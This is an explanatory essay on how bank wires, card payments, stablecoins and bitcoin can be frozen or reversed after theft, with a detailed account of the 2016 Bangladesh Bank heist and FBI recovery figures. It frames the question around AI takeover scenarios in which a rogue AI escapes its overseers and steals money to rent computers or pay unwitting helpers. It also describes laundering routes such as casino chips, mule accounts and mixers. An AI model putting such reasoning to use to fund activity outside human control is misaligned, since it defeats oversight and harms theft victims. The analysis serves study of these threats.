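# Can Digitally Stolen Money Be Kept? Freezes, Reversals and Recoveries, and What They Mean for a Rogue AI

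## How bank money, stablecoins and bitcoin are recorded, and who can undo a transfer

Most money now has no physical form. A bank deposit, a dollar stablecoin and a bitcoin are all entries in a ledger, a record of who holds how much. An intruder who takes control of an account over a network can order a transfer to another name. Would that intruder, whether a person or an AI system, still have the money a week later?

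Some arguments about AI takeover depend on whether digitally stolen money can be kept. They imagine a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Such a system would need money at some point, perhaps to rent computers or to pay people who do not know whom they are working for, and these arguments assume that it could steal the money if it were good enough at hacking. This requires the system both to break in and to keep what it takes. Hacking skill is of limited use if a bank can reverse the transfer soon afterwards. A thief may also keep the money only briefly, in which case $1 billion held for two days is worth whatever the thief can buy and collect in that time. Human thieves have already stolen billions of dollars through computer networks, so there is evidence on what happens to the money afterwards.

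Whether a holding lasts depends on who can change the ledger. In October 2025 Paxos, which issues a dollar token named PYUSD, mistakenly created $300 trillion of it, more than twice the yearly output of the world economy. The tokens were valid entries on the public ledger until Paxos destroyed them about 22 minutes later, according to the ledger times given in *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues, 2026).

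In payments, finality is the point after which neither the payer nor the payer's bank can cancel a payment. *Application of the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures to stablecoin arrangements* (2022), joint guidance from CPMI-IOSCO, international committees of central banks and securities regulators, describes it as a "legally defined moment". Finality does not prevent a court, the police or the institution where the money arrived from acting against the recipient.

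### Bank deposits and wires

A deposit is a debt that a bank owes its customer, and the bank records it on its own ledger. If Ann pays Ben $100 and both use the same bank, the bank lowers Ann's balance and raises Ben's, and it has the technical means to reverse both changes. If Ben uses another bank, the two banks have to settle with each other. The Bank of England describes final settlement as a transfer of balances between accounts that the participants hold with a settlement provider, often the central bank. For payments abroad, a bank commonly keeps a deposit with a foreign bank, called a correspondent, which makes payments on its instructions.

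In the United States, many large payments go over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve Banks run. When Ann pays Ben this way, her bank lowers her balance and sends an order to a Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank debits the account of Ann's bank and credits the account of Ben's bank, which then raises Ben's balance. The payment changes three ledgers, each kept by a different institution. The Federal Reserve (2025) describes Fedwire settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". A single payment can be just under $10 billion, although the median in 2024 was about $18,000.

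Fedwire transfers are less reversible than the common picture of bank money suggests. Regulation J, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), applies Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to these transfers. New York's text of the cancellation rule, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), lets a sender cancel freely only if the notice arrives early enough for the receiving bank to act on it before accepting the order. After acceptance, the receiving bank has to agree, or a rule of the payment system has to allow the cancellation without its agreement.

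Once Ben's bank has accepted the order, the grounds for cancelling it also narrow. The order must stem from an unauthorised payment or from a mistake: a duplicate, a payment to someone not entitled to it, or an overpayment. An order that a hacker sent can qualify as unauthorised, so the victim's bank has grounds for a recall, which is a request that the receiving bank return the money, but it cannot force that bank to agree. If another bank is in the middle of the chain, that bank must also cancel its own onward order, or the first cancellation has no effect. If Ben has already emptied the account, his bank can pursue him only as far as the law on mistake and restitution allows.

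Banks "can stop or reverse payments when warranted", according to *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter of the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Banks can do both, but stopping a payment is far easier than reversing one. A bank can hold a suspicious order that it has not yet accepted. Fedwire is closed from 7 p.m. on Friday to 9 p.m. on Sunday, Eastern time, so a victim who notices the theft in that gap may still be in time to have the payment stopped.

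After a wire becomes final, the victim's main protection is where the money has gone. Only eligible institutions can hold balances at a central bank, so an outsider who breaks into a bank's Fedwire connection has to send the money to another bank, which credits a customer's account. That bank has the customer's name on file, can block the account, and must obey the courts where it operates. Even though the payment is final, the thief has to turn the money into cash, goods or cryptocurrency before the bank blocks the account.

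### Card payments

A card payment feels faster than a wire, but the recipient waits much longer before the money is safe. *SoK* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of card networks and stablecoins, divides a card payment into five phases. The shop's terminal first captures the card details. The cardholder's bank then approves or declines the payment within seconds, and an approval places a hold on the customer's money without moving it. The card network adds up what the banks owe one another, and the banks settle, typically one or two business days after the purchase.

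The fifth phase, recourse, continues after that. If the cardholder disputes the payment, the cardholder's bank can reclaim the money from the merchant's bank and the merchant through a chargeback. According to Visa's *updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*, a notice from the COVID-19 pandemic, customers of a bankrupt merchant had up to 120 days to dispute a payment, counted from the last date they expected their goods. The transfer between the banks is therefore final in a day or two, but the merchant can still lose the money to a dispute for months.

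One common scheme is to set up a fake shop and charge stolen cards through it, but the card network can take that money back. Another is to buy laptops with the stolen cards. The thief then receives the laptops, and the chargeback falls on the honest shop that sold them.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, nearly always the US dollar. It exists on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly. The BIS put the total value of stablecoins at about $320 billion at the end of May 2026. The two main issuers are Tether, whose token is USDT, and Circle, whose token is USDC. Each holds reserves such as cash and short-term government debt and promises to redeem its tokens for dollars.

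A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, records who holds which stablecoin tokens. Holders can send tokens to one another at any hour without asking the issuer, and the transfer becomes final under the blockchain's rules. As with bitcoin, neither the sender nor the sender's bank can then reverse it.

But the issuer controls the program, and the large issuers have kept the power to block particular addresses. Circle's terms allow it to freeze USDC at any address it blocks, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). Issuers can act quickly. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, an exchange (a company where people trade cryptocurrencies for one another or for ordinary money). Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's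 $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which cites figures from the tracing firm TRM Labs.

Freezing a stolen stablecoin stops the thief from moving it but does not by itself return it to the victim. The issuer can freeze tokens even after a transfer is final, and this power has no built-in deadline, so tokens that arrived a year ago are as easy to block as tokens that arrived this morning. In this respect, a stolen stablecoin is less secure for the thief than wired money that has already been withdrawn as cash.

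### Bitcoin, ether and private keys

Bitcoin and ether are native coins, the blockchains' own currencies, which no company issues or can freeze. The holder has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from a cryptocurrency address. To make a payment, the holder's software uses the key to digitally sign an instruction. Computers on the network check the signature against a matching public key, without learning the private one, and add the payment to the next block of transactions.

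No one checks who is signing. A thief who copies the key can move the coins just as the owner could, and an owner who loses the only copy can no longer move them. Security also depends on nobody being able to work out a private key from its public key. Aronoff and colleagues note that a powerful enough quantum computer could do this on most major blockchains.

Public blockchains have no central authority to resolve errors or reverse transactions, which BIS lists among their weaknesses. Aronoff and colleagues add that validators, the participants who put transactions in order, typically have no customer relationship with the people who use the system. Validators do choose which transactions to include, so they could block a thief's transactions if enough of them acted together. In a few cases, the users and operators of a blockchain have collectively changed its rules or records after a theft.

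On some blockchains a transfer becomes final when it meets a fixed rule, but on others, including bitcoin, it only becomes less and less likely to be undone. The network can briefly have two competing versions of its latest blocks, and it later discards one of them along with any payments that appear only there. Each block added after a payment makes it less likely that the payment will be discarded, though CPMI-IOSCO says the chance of revocation "converges to, but never reaches, zero". People receiving large payments deal with this risk by waiting for more blocks.

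CPMI-IOSCO also distinguish technical settlement, when the ledger shows that a transfer has happened, from legal finality, and they warn that the two may not coincide. They are concerned with competing versions of a ledger, but a theft creates a similar mismatch. The blockchain shows the coins at the thief's address, while the victim may still be the legal owner. With a bank deposit, a court can resolve the mismatch by giving an order to the bank. With a native coin, the thief may be the only person the court can order, and the order can't move the coins until someone produces the private key.

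Many bitcoin owners, however, keep their coins at an exchange, which holds the keys and records each customer's balance in its own database. That balance works much like a bank deposit, and the exchange can lock it. A thief can hold native coins for years without using an exchange, but selling a large amount usually means eventually dealing with one, or with someone who uses one.

### Traced, frozen, forfeited, recovered

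Reports of large thefts often conflate different sums. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the freezes as "cutting estimated losses to $3 billion to $4 billion", as if Binance had already recovered the frozen tokens. *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026) is more careful. It cites Ari Redbord of TRM Labs for the amount blocked in roughly the first hour and adds that recovering more may take further tracing and legal action.

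A hypothetical theft of $100 shows how far apart the sums can be. Suppose a thief breaks into an exchange and takes $45 in stablecoins and $55 in ether, and market prices stay constant. The issuer freezes $30 of the stablecoins. The thief swaps the other $15 for ether, losing $5 to fees and bad prices, and now has $65 in ether. The thief sends $10 of that to a second exchange, which recognises the coins and locks them. The thief sells another $20 to a broker for cash and spends the cash. The last $35 stays at addresses the thief controls, after $10 of it has passed through a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins so that deposits are hard to match to withdrawals.

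Two years later, a court orders the forfeiture of $25 of the frozen money, which transfers ownership to the state. The state repays $20 to the robbed exchange and keeps $5 while it considers other claims.

| Where the $100 is | After one week | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $40 | $15 |
| Forfeited to the state, not yet repaid | $0 | $5 |
| Recovered by the victim | $0 | $20 |
| Lost in conversion | $5 | $5 |
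| Held by the thief, unspent | $35 | $35 |
| Spent by the thief | $20 | $20 |

Tracing has no row because it describes what investigators know, and anyone can be holding traced money. After a week, investigators have traced $65, made up of the $40 that is frozen and $25 of the thief's ether. They can no longer follow the $10 that went through the mixer. A newspaper could accurately report that week that investigators had traced $65 or that companies had frozen $40. It would be wrong to subtract the frozen money and report a loss of $60, because the victim is still missing all $100. Two years later, the victim is missing $80.

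The thief's gain is just as easy to misstate. The thief has spent only $20 and can still move the other $35, but police who find the private key five years later can take all $35.

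## The 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft and ten years of recovery efforts

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out about $951 million of its reserves. About $101 million left New York. Bangladesh has since recovered about $35 million and is still in court over the rest.

Much of what is public about the theft comes from Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received most of the money. *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Masley, 2022), a New York judge's ruling, summarises the complaint. The judge assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether the case could go ahead, and RCBC denies liability.

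### Thirty-six forged orders

Since 1972 Bangladesh Bank has kept its reserves in an account at the New York Fed. To pay someone from that account, staff in Dhaka send an order over SWIFT, a network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. SWIFT holds no money, so a payment happens only when the bank that keeps the account changes its ledger. The hackers could therefore take money from the account by sending the New York Fed orders that seemed to come from Dhaka, without breaking into the Fed itself.

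The hackers began emailing malicious links to Bangladesh Bank employees in January 2015, and by 29 January 2016 they could log in to the bank's SWIFT system with its own credentials. The accounts meant to receive the stolen money had been ready since May 2015, when a branch of RCBC on Jupiter Street in Makati, part of greater Manila, opened five dollar accounts with $500 in each. According to the complaint, the driving licences used to open them were fake and the signatures did not match. RCBC posted a thank-you letter to each of the five customers, and four came back as undeliverable. The accounts then lay unused for almost nine months.

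According to the complaint, as quoted in a later ruling of the same name (Masley, 2023), the hackers logged in at about 8:36 p.m. on Thursday 4 February 2016, after Bangladesh Bank had closed for the day. Between 8:55 and 10:30 p.m., while it was still morning in New York, they sent 36 orders for nearly $1 billion.

The New York Fed accepted one of the orders, which sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, and rejected the other 35 because they lacked the names of the US correspondent banks that should pass the money on. It explained the problem to Bangladesh Bank over SWIFT. The hackers were reading the replies, and they added the missing details to 34 of the orders and sent them again between 11:30 p.m. and 1 a.m. The New York Fed then processed four of them, worth $81 million in total. Most accounts put the theft attempt at 35 orders and $951 million, probably because they leave out the one order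 that the hackers never corrected.

The New York Fed stopped the remaining 30 orders, worth about $850 million, which were the largest part of the attempted theft. Reuters reported later in 2016 that the street name "Jupiter" in the branch's address had helped save the money. An oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran had the same name, and the match led Fed staff to look more closely at the orders. The hackers had the same access to Dhaka's systems for these orders as for those that succeeded.

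The $20 million was meant for a supposed charity with an account at Pan Asia Banking Corporation in Sri Lanka. The hackers had misspelled a word in the order, which raised suspicion, and the Sri Lankan bank sent the money back.

### How the hackers gained four days

Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system printed messages automatically, and staff used the printouts to check the day's payments. The hackers' malware stopped the printing. On the morning of Friday 5 February, an official found no printouts and assumed it was an ordinary fault because the printer had failed before. Few people were at work, since Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. Staff got the messages printing again on Saturday and saw the New York Fed's queries, but by then it was the weekend in New York. On Sunday, offices in Dhaka were open, but those in New York and Manila were closed. New York offices reopened on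 Monday 8 February, while Manila offices stayed closed for the Lunar New Year.

By then the money had been in Manila since Friday. The New York Fed had sent it over Fedwire to RCBC's accounts at three US banks: $26 million in two payments to Wells Fargo, $30 million to Bank of New York Mellon and $25 million to Citibank. RCBC then credited four of its five dormant accounts. The wires were ordinary and complete, and Bangladesh Bank now depended on RCBC to hold the money. A later section covers the rules on recalling wires.

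Late on Friday morning, according to the complaint, a casino owner named Kim Wong rang the branch manager, Maia Deguito, to ask whether a deposit had arrived. The branch opened another account that day in the name of a trading company, Centurytex, and within minutes moved $22.7 million into it. The branch recorded this as a cash withdrawal followed by a cash deposit, so the records did not show a direct transfer. Some of the money then went to Philrem, a licensed remittance company, which changed it into pesos. The branch also had 20 million pesos, about $380,000, brought over in cash. According to one of two versions of the story, two employees handed it over in a cardboard box in the car park. The security cameras were out of order from 4 to 9 February.

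On Friday evening, RCBC placed a hold on the fake accounts and the Centurytex account. The complaint alleges that a senior executive had the hold lifted 45 minutes later.

On Monday 8 February, Bangladesh Bank sent RCBC three SWIFT messages asking it to stop payment and freeze three of the accounts. Nobody at RCBC saw them that day, because somebody had logged the bank out of SWIFT at 6:54 a.m. on Sunday. RCBC logged back in at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday and forwarded the requests to the Jupiter branch, where the alleged accomplices worked. By 11:37 a.m. the branch had nearly emptied the accounts. RCBC put a hold on them at about 3:31 p.m., when $68,335.63 was left.

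About $58.2 million left the accounts that Tuesday morning, 72% of what RCBC had received. A hold that lasted from Friday evening would have kept at least that much. So would a quick response to the stop requests at 9:11 a.m., even though they arrived four days after the theft. Most of the money sat in the accounts for four days, so speed doesn't explain the thieves' success. They succeeded because offices were closed and, if Bangladesh Bank is right, because they had help inside RCBC.

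The money stayed at RCBC that morning, but most of it moved to other accounts there, in the names of Centurytex and Philrem. Philrem changed $32 million into pesos at the bank on Tuesday and another $15 million on Wednesday, the day after RCBC had assured Bangladesh Bank that it was holding the "remaining proceeds". Another $13 million went to a currency exchange business, then came back to Philrem's RCBC account on Thursday. RCBC's hold applied to the accounts that had first received the money, so a transfer to another customer was enough to get around it.

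### Chips and cash

According to the complaint, Philrem passed on nearly all of the $81 million in three ways. It sent 1.365 billion pesos ($29 million) to the company that runs the Solaire casino and about 1 billion pesos (roughly $21 million) to the company behind the Midas casino, which Wong owned. It delivered about $30.6 million in cash, in pesos and dollars, to a man named Weikang Xu and "likely" to Wong, either at the Solaire or at the home of one of Philrem's owners.

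The Solaire turned its share into chips for Xu and 19 other people. These were "non-negotiable" chips, which a player can bet but cannot cash in. Most of the players swapped them for chips issued by junkets, businesses that run private rooms for rich gamblers inside a casino. Players then bet the chips and took their winnings in a form they could cash in. They ended each night with "clean, untraceable cash", according to the complaint.

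Each movement of the money had left an entry in a bank's ledger under a customer's name, even if a false one, but these entries stopped at the casinos. A casino can count the chips it sells, but someone who leaves with cash might have brought it along or won it from the house or another player. Some of the stolen money may also have stayed with the casinos as ordinary gambling losses. Until 2017, Philippine law exempted casinos from the anti-money-laundering rules that required banks to report large or suspicious transactions to the authorities.

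Gambling is a slow way to launder tens of millions of dollars. Players were still betting the money at the Midas on 2 March, and at the Solaire until 10 March, over a month after the theft. The delay gave the authorities a second chance to catch some of it, but Bangladesh Bank had kept the theft from the public. Bangladeshis learned of it about a month afterwards from a Philippine newspaper, according to *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025), a report by the news site bdnews24, and the governor of Bangladesh Bank had to resign over the secrecy. Play at the Solaire continued for more than a week after the Philippine press had reported that the money was there. When the casino ended the sessions, it confiscated chips and cash worth about 109 million pesos, or 8% of what it had received. At the Midas, chips worth 40 million pesos remained out of 550 million.

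The hackers also needed people to open the accounts, approve the withdrawals, change the currency, carry the cash and gamble with the chips. It is unclear how much of the money these people kept and how much reached the hackers, whom Bangladesh Bank believes to be North Korean. North Korean hackers later stole far larger sums from cryptocurrency companies, and they could launder that money without casinos.

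### What came back in 2016, and the criminal cases

Almost all the money that Bangladesh has recovered came back within ten months of the theft. The $20 million from Sri Lanka came first. RCBC returned about $68,000 on 16 February 2016, according to *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025), a report by Bangladesh's state news agency, BSS. That is almost exactly what was left in the fake accounts after the withdrawals, so RCBC appears to have returned only the remains of the stolen money.

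In November 2016 the Philippine government returned about $15.25 million it had recovered from a casino owner. Investigators knew who he was and could pressure him, which was not true of most of the people who had left with cash.

The Philippine central bank fined RCBC 1 billion pesos (about $20 million) in August 2016. RCBC paid in full, but none of the money went to Bangladesh. In 2019 a Philippine court convicted Deguito on eight counts of money laundering.

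The police investigation in Bangladesh has produced much less. A Bangladesh Bank official filed the case on 15 March 2016 without naming a suspect. On 25 November 2026, the Criminal Investigation Department (CID) missed the deadline for its report for the hundredth time, according to a Bengali-language article by bdnews24 (2026), and the court gave it until 30 December.

### Ten years of lawsuits in New York

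Bangladesh Bank first sued in a US federal court in Manhattan in 2019, under a law against racketeering, but that suit failed. On 27 May 2020 the bank filed a second suit in New York state court against RCBC, several of its employees, Philrem, the casino companies and others.

The parties then spent almost four years arguing about whether the case belonged in New York. On 8 April 2022 the court released the two casino companies, which had dealt with the money only in the Philippines. RCBC asked to be released too, arguing that it had used its US correspondent accounts only to route funds and that the harm had begun with the hack in Bangladesh. Masley refused on 13 January 2023, reasoning that the theft happened when the New York Fed carried out the orders and that the stolen funds "would have no place to go without RCBC's New York accounts".

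This reasoning would apply to many thefts of dollars. A thief stealing dollars from a bank usually has to move them through a US correspondent account, and a foreign bank that receives the money may have to answer for it in an American court. Because the bank has branches and a licence, it can't ignore the court as the thief can.

Mediation between the two sides failed in May 2023. On 29 February 2024 an appeals court let the case continue, but threw out three claims that RCBC had wrongfully taken property and dropped four RCBC officers from the suit, according to the bank's accounts for 2025 (RCBC, 2026). The New York Appellate Digest reports that the court dropped the officers because Bangladesh Bank had not shown that the court had jurisdiction over them. The suit had also accused RCBC of fraud and unjust enrichment and demanded the return of the stolen money, according to *RCBC appeal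 denied* (Camus).

The two sides began questioning witnesses under oath in May 2025. In her ruling of 4 February 2026, Masley counted more than 500 objections by two lawyers during the questioning of one former RCBC employee and more than 400 by RCBC's lawyer during another session. She appointed retired judges to supervise the questioning. Bangladesh Bank also asked the court to make RCBC hand over full copies of documents it had partly blacked out on bank secrecy grounds, including reports on suspicious transactions. On 21 April 2026 Masley agreed to keep a set of filings from the public because disclosure would apparently break Philippine secrecy law, though the parties and their lawyers could still read them. She marked the order as non-final, so the lawsuit was still open.

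RCBC says the documents exchanged so far do not "clearly establish" that its officers or directors took part in the wrongdoing or knew of it. This statement is narrower than it may seem, because Deguito, a branch manager, has already been convicted. The harder question in New York is how far responsibility extends above her. The lifted hold matters a great deal to that question because Bangladesh Bank says senior management lifted it.

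RCBC and Bangladesh Bank are also in court against each other in Makati. In February 2024, the judge took under consideration whether Bangladesh Bank is immune from being sued because it is part of a foreign state.

### The order that newspapers reported as a seizure

On 18 September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC under Bangladesh's law against money laundering. The CID had applied for the order and announced it three days later. *$81m seized from RCBC in Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* (2025), a report on the news site Banglanews24, began with the words "Authorities have confiscated USD 81 million".

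In its statement, the CID had described a seizure, but its chief, Sibgat Ullah, clarified at the press briefing that the money had yet to be seized, bdnews24 reported. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) adds that he could not say how long recovery would take or whether RCBC had acknowledged the order.

The Financial Express described the order as covering funds "still held at RCBC". If the figures in the New York complaint are right, RCBC no longer holds any of the funds, because the branch emptied the accounts in February 2016 and RCBC returned what was left a week later. The order therefore requires RCBC to pay the full $81 million of its own money, although Bangladesh had already recovered over $15 million of that sum from the Philippines.

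A Dhaka court's order cannot by itself take money from a bank in Manila, so Bangladesh sent the order to the Philippines, where the authorities would have to carry it out. An adviser to the Bangladeshi home ministry called this a "fully administrative process", according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. That description was optimistic, because RCBC disputes the underlying claim and has been fighting Bangladesh Bank in court for years.

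There is no sign that RCBC has paid. Its amended accounts, published in March 2026, describe the American and Philippine cases and the 2016 fine, but mention neither the Dhaka order nor any payment to Bangladesh. They also repeat the bank's denial of liability. In August, BSS's *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026) still put the amount recovered from the Philippines at about $15 million. So did bdnews24 on 25 November, 14 months after the order.

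### How much is still missing

The table below uses the $15.25 million figure for the money that the Philippines returned and counts RCBC's $68,000 separately.

| | Amount | Share of the $101m that moved | Share of the $951m requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the New York Fed | $850m | – | 89.4% |
| Returned from Sri Lanka | $20m | 19.8% | 2.1% |
| Returned by the Philippine government | $15.25m | 15.1% | 1.6% |
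| Returned by RCBC | $0.07m | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| Still missing | $65.7m | 65.0% | 6.9% |

In November 2026, bdnews24 put the missing amount at $66.4 million, which implies that slightly less came back from the Philippines. The CID has also used a lower recovery figure, $14 million. The difference changes the shares by less than two percentage points.

The 7% figure is the better measure of how hard it is to rob a central bank, because the New York Fed stopped most of the orders before any money moved. The 65% figure is more useful for judging whether thieves keep what they manage to move, but it averages two very different outcomes. The Sri Lankan bank returned everything it received, while 81% of the money that went to Manila is still missing.

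The hackers themselves kept at most 65%, since the people who moved the money for them may have taken a share and the casinos may have won some of it. The New York case will not determine how much the hackers kept. If Bangladesh Bank wins, RCBC will have to pay, and the people who left the casinos with the cash will lose nothing.

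## Chargebacks, wire recalls and court clawbacks

Bangladesh Bank first asked another bank to hold its money and, when that failed, went to court. Companies that lose money to payment fraud usually take the same steps, on a smaller scale and with more help from the police. Cardholders have an easier route, because they can get their money back under the card networks' rules without a court or a police investigation.

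### How a disputed card payment reaches the merchant

Suppose a thief uses Carol's card details to buy a $2,000 camera from an online shop on 1 March. The banks settle the payment on 3 March and the shop posts the camera. Carol finds the charge on 10 June and tells her bank that she did not make it.

Her bank sends the dispute to the company that processes the shop's card payments, which forwards it to the shop. The shop can then accept the dispute and pay the $2,000, or reject it and send back evidence, according to Visa's *Merchant Dispute Resolution Best Practices* (2019). Chargebacks911, which helps merchants fight disputes, says the shop has 30 days to respond at each stage. Carol is in time, because the usual 120-day limit runs until 29 June. Chargeflow, which also helps merchants fight disputes, says a longer limit of 540 days covers only some delayed deliveries, such as pre-orders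 and travel.

In a fraud case, the shop starts at a disadvantage. Visa assigns liability automatically when the cardholder's bank files the dispute, according to the payments company SeamlessChex. The shop's bank then has 30 days to contest that decision, in a stage called pre-arbitration. If the two banks still disagree, either has 10 days to ask Visa for a binding ruling. A ruling has cost $600 since April 2025, so few shops would go that far over a $300 sale. The shop also goes without the money during the dispute. The payment processor Adyen, for example, returns the disputed amount only once the shop has won.

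The shop's best protection is a check called 3D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank asks the buyer to confirm the purchase, for instance with a code sent to a phone. If the shop used it, the cardholder's bank generally bears the loss from fraud. Without it, the shop would probably lose the dispute, since it can't show that Carol placed the order. Carol would then get her $2,000 back, the shop would be out both the camera and the money, and the thief would still have the camera.

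The chargebacks didn't require anyone to find the thief, and they worked more than three months after the theft. The shop's contract obliges it to accept chargebacks, and it wants to keep taking cards. A thief who runs a fake shop doesn't care about that and may empty its account before the disputes arrive. The fake shop's bank then has to bear the loss, which gives banks a reason to hold back part of a new merchant's takings.

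### The law on recalling a wire

A company that wires money to a fraudster has no right comparable to Carol's. Many of these cases are business email compromise, in which the fraudster takes over or imitates the email account of a supplier or executive and asks staff to pay into a new bank account. The staff then send a real payment order, which passes all of their bank's security checks.

In the United States, section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the cancellation of that order, as it does for a Fedwire theft. The company's own bank usually has to agree to the cancellation first, then each bank down the chain, ending with the one where the fraudster has an account. If the sender and bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation notice must also pass that procedure unless the bank waives the requirement, according to the New York State Senate's text of the section.

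A company that was tricked into making a payment is in a weaker legal position than one that was hacked. A hacker's payment order counts as unauthorised, but an employee's order is authorised even if the employee was deceived, so the tricked company has to show that it paid the wrong person by mistake.

The last bank may hesitate even then, because its customer could turn out to be honest and sue. Section 4A-211 makes the sender liable for the bank's losses and legal costs if a cancellation goes wrong. This is why the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a guide for victims and banks, advises victims to request a letter of indemnity along with the recall. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls the rules "quite bank-friendly" in its discussion of a Pennsylvania case in which a hacker tricked a law firm into wiring $580,000 to a nonexistent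 client.

### How the FBI gets banks to freeze accounts

A bank that has received stolen money is more likely to respond to the FBI than to a stranger who calls about the wire. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual report on internet crime, describes home buyers who lost over $449,000 in August 2025 to someone impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers tried several times to reach the receiving bank, without success. After the buyers complained to the FBI, its team contacted the bank, which confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

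The FBI set up the Recovery Asset Team in February 2018. A victim files an online complaint with the details of the transfer. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends those details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks it to freeze the account. The bank replies, and the team informs the FBI field office that will investigate. If the money has moved on and the team learns where it went, the team can ask the next bank for a freeze too. For transfers abroad, it works with FBI staff at US embassies, foreign police and the US Treasury. The FBI calls this procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

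| Transfers in 2025 | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833m | $507m | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331m | $172m | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164m | $679m | 58% |

The international figure for attempted theft is the total minus the domestic figure. The average domestic case involved about $233,000, and the average international case involved about $1 million.

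A thief probably has a better chance of keeping a stolen wire than this table suggests (a little under 50%), because the table leaves out victims who never complained and complaints that did not meet the team's criteria. Americans reported losing over $2.9 billion to call-centre fraud alone in 2025, about two and a half times the amount the team tried to freeze in all its cases.

The share frozen has also been falling. In 2023 the team froze $538 million of $758 million in domestic cases, or 71%, according to an earlier edition of the FBI guide. One likely reason for the drop to 61% is that the team now handles more account takeovers, in which the thief gets into the victim's bank account and may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks. The team then has to reach all of those banks before the thief's helpers withdraw the money.

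The FBI's guide calls the 61% a "recovery rate", but it measures money frozen, not money returned to victims. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, reports the two amounts separately for money sent abroad. Since 2015 its Rapid Response Program has helped to stop $1.8 billion and to return just over $1 billion of it to 5,790 victims. Between 20 January 2025 and April 2026 it helped to stop $268.2 million and return $157.3 million, or 59%, though some of the rest may still be on its way back. If the same share of the money frozen in the FBI's international cases of 2025 were returned, the victims would recover about 30% of what they lost.

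According to its press release, FinCEN passes information to its counterpart abroad and encourages the authorities there to stop the money and return it under their own laws. FinCEN cannot order a foreign bank to do anything.

### A freeze that caught a second theft

In March 2025 a fraudster posing as a title company, a firm that handles the paperwork and money in an American house sale, persuaded an elderly buyer in Missouri to wire over $1.3 million. The FBI team got the recipient's account frozen and found that it had also received money from other victims. The account's owner was a victim too, and had been told by scammers to send $1 million on to an account in Hong Kong. The team asked its partners there to freeze that account as well.

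Meanwhile, someone posing as an employee of a contractor had got into a payment system used by the City of Portland, Oregon, and changed the contractor's bank details. The city's next payment went to the account that the FBI had flagged for the Missouri theft. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank asked Portland's bank whether the payment instructions were genuine.

The money was still there on 16 April, more than two weeks after the city reported the theft, when FBI agents seized $6,748,680 under a warrant. Prosecutors then asked a court to order the money forfeited so that they could return it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025). Portland was lucky that the thief used the same account twice. A human or AI that steals by wire needs a supply of bank accounts in other people's names,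 and each account becomes useless once a bank blocks it.

### What delay and distance do to the odds

FinCEN says it is most likely to stop or recover a wire if the victim reports it within 72 hours. In WTOP's *‘Hours count, minutes count’* (2024), a Secret Service agent gave a shorter window of 24 to 48 hours and said victims often call when "there's little we can do". Both figures are rules of thumb from people who handle such cases, not measured success rates.

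The limits depend on how soon the thief empties the first account, which on instant-payment systems can happen before the victim notices anything. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud in Brazil, sets the median delay before the first onward transfer at three minutes, based on a real case from the country's central bank. About a third of its simulated victims take a median of 20 minutes to complain, and the rest take a median of 120 hours. By then the money has usually moved to a hub that mixes several victims' payments and sends them on in batches. It then passes through more accounts before the thieves cash out.

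Banks can therefore act within minutes of a complaint and still find nothing in the first account. But thieves do not always move the money that fast. A clinic in Hong Kong sent €2.32 million to a supposed seller of face masks, who had 14 bank accounts in seven countries. The police intervened more than a week later and still stopped €1.73 million (75%), according to Hong Kong Police.

Attempted thefts are also more likely to succeed when the money is sent to another country. Simpson and Moore, in *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, studied 7,925 attempted thefts that victims reported to the FBI between January and September 2017. Victims lost money in 77% of cases where the recipient's bank was in a different country from their own bank, compared with 56% where both banks were in the same country. The data are old and include only thefts that victims chose to report,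 but the 2025 figures point in the same direction.

Simpson and Moore also found that the thieves got some money in 53% of the cases but took only 35% of the total, $480 million out of $1.36 billion. Attempts to steal more than $1 million made up 2.2% of the blocked transfers but over two thirds of the blocked money. Very large transfers may be easier to notice, or their victims may try harder to get the money back.

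### $42 million sent to Timor-Leste

Police in the victim's country often have no direct contact at the foreign bank, so in 2022 Interpol launched I-GRIP, which lets them ask police elsewhere to block a payment. Its largest success for Singapore began on 15 July 2024, when a commodity firm there received an email that seemed to come from a supplier but had a slightly different address. The email asked the firm to send a pending payment to a new account in Timor-Leste.

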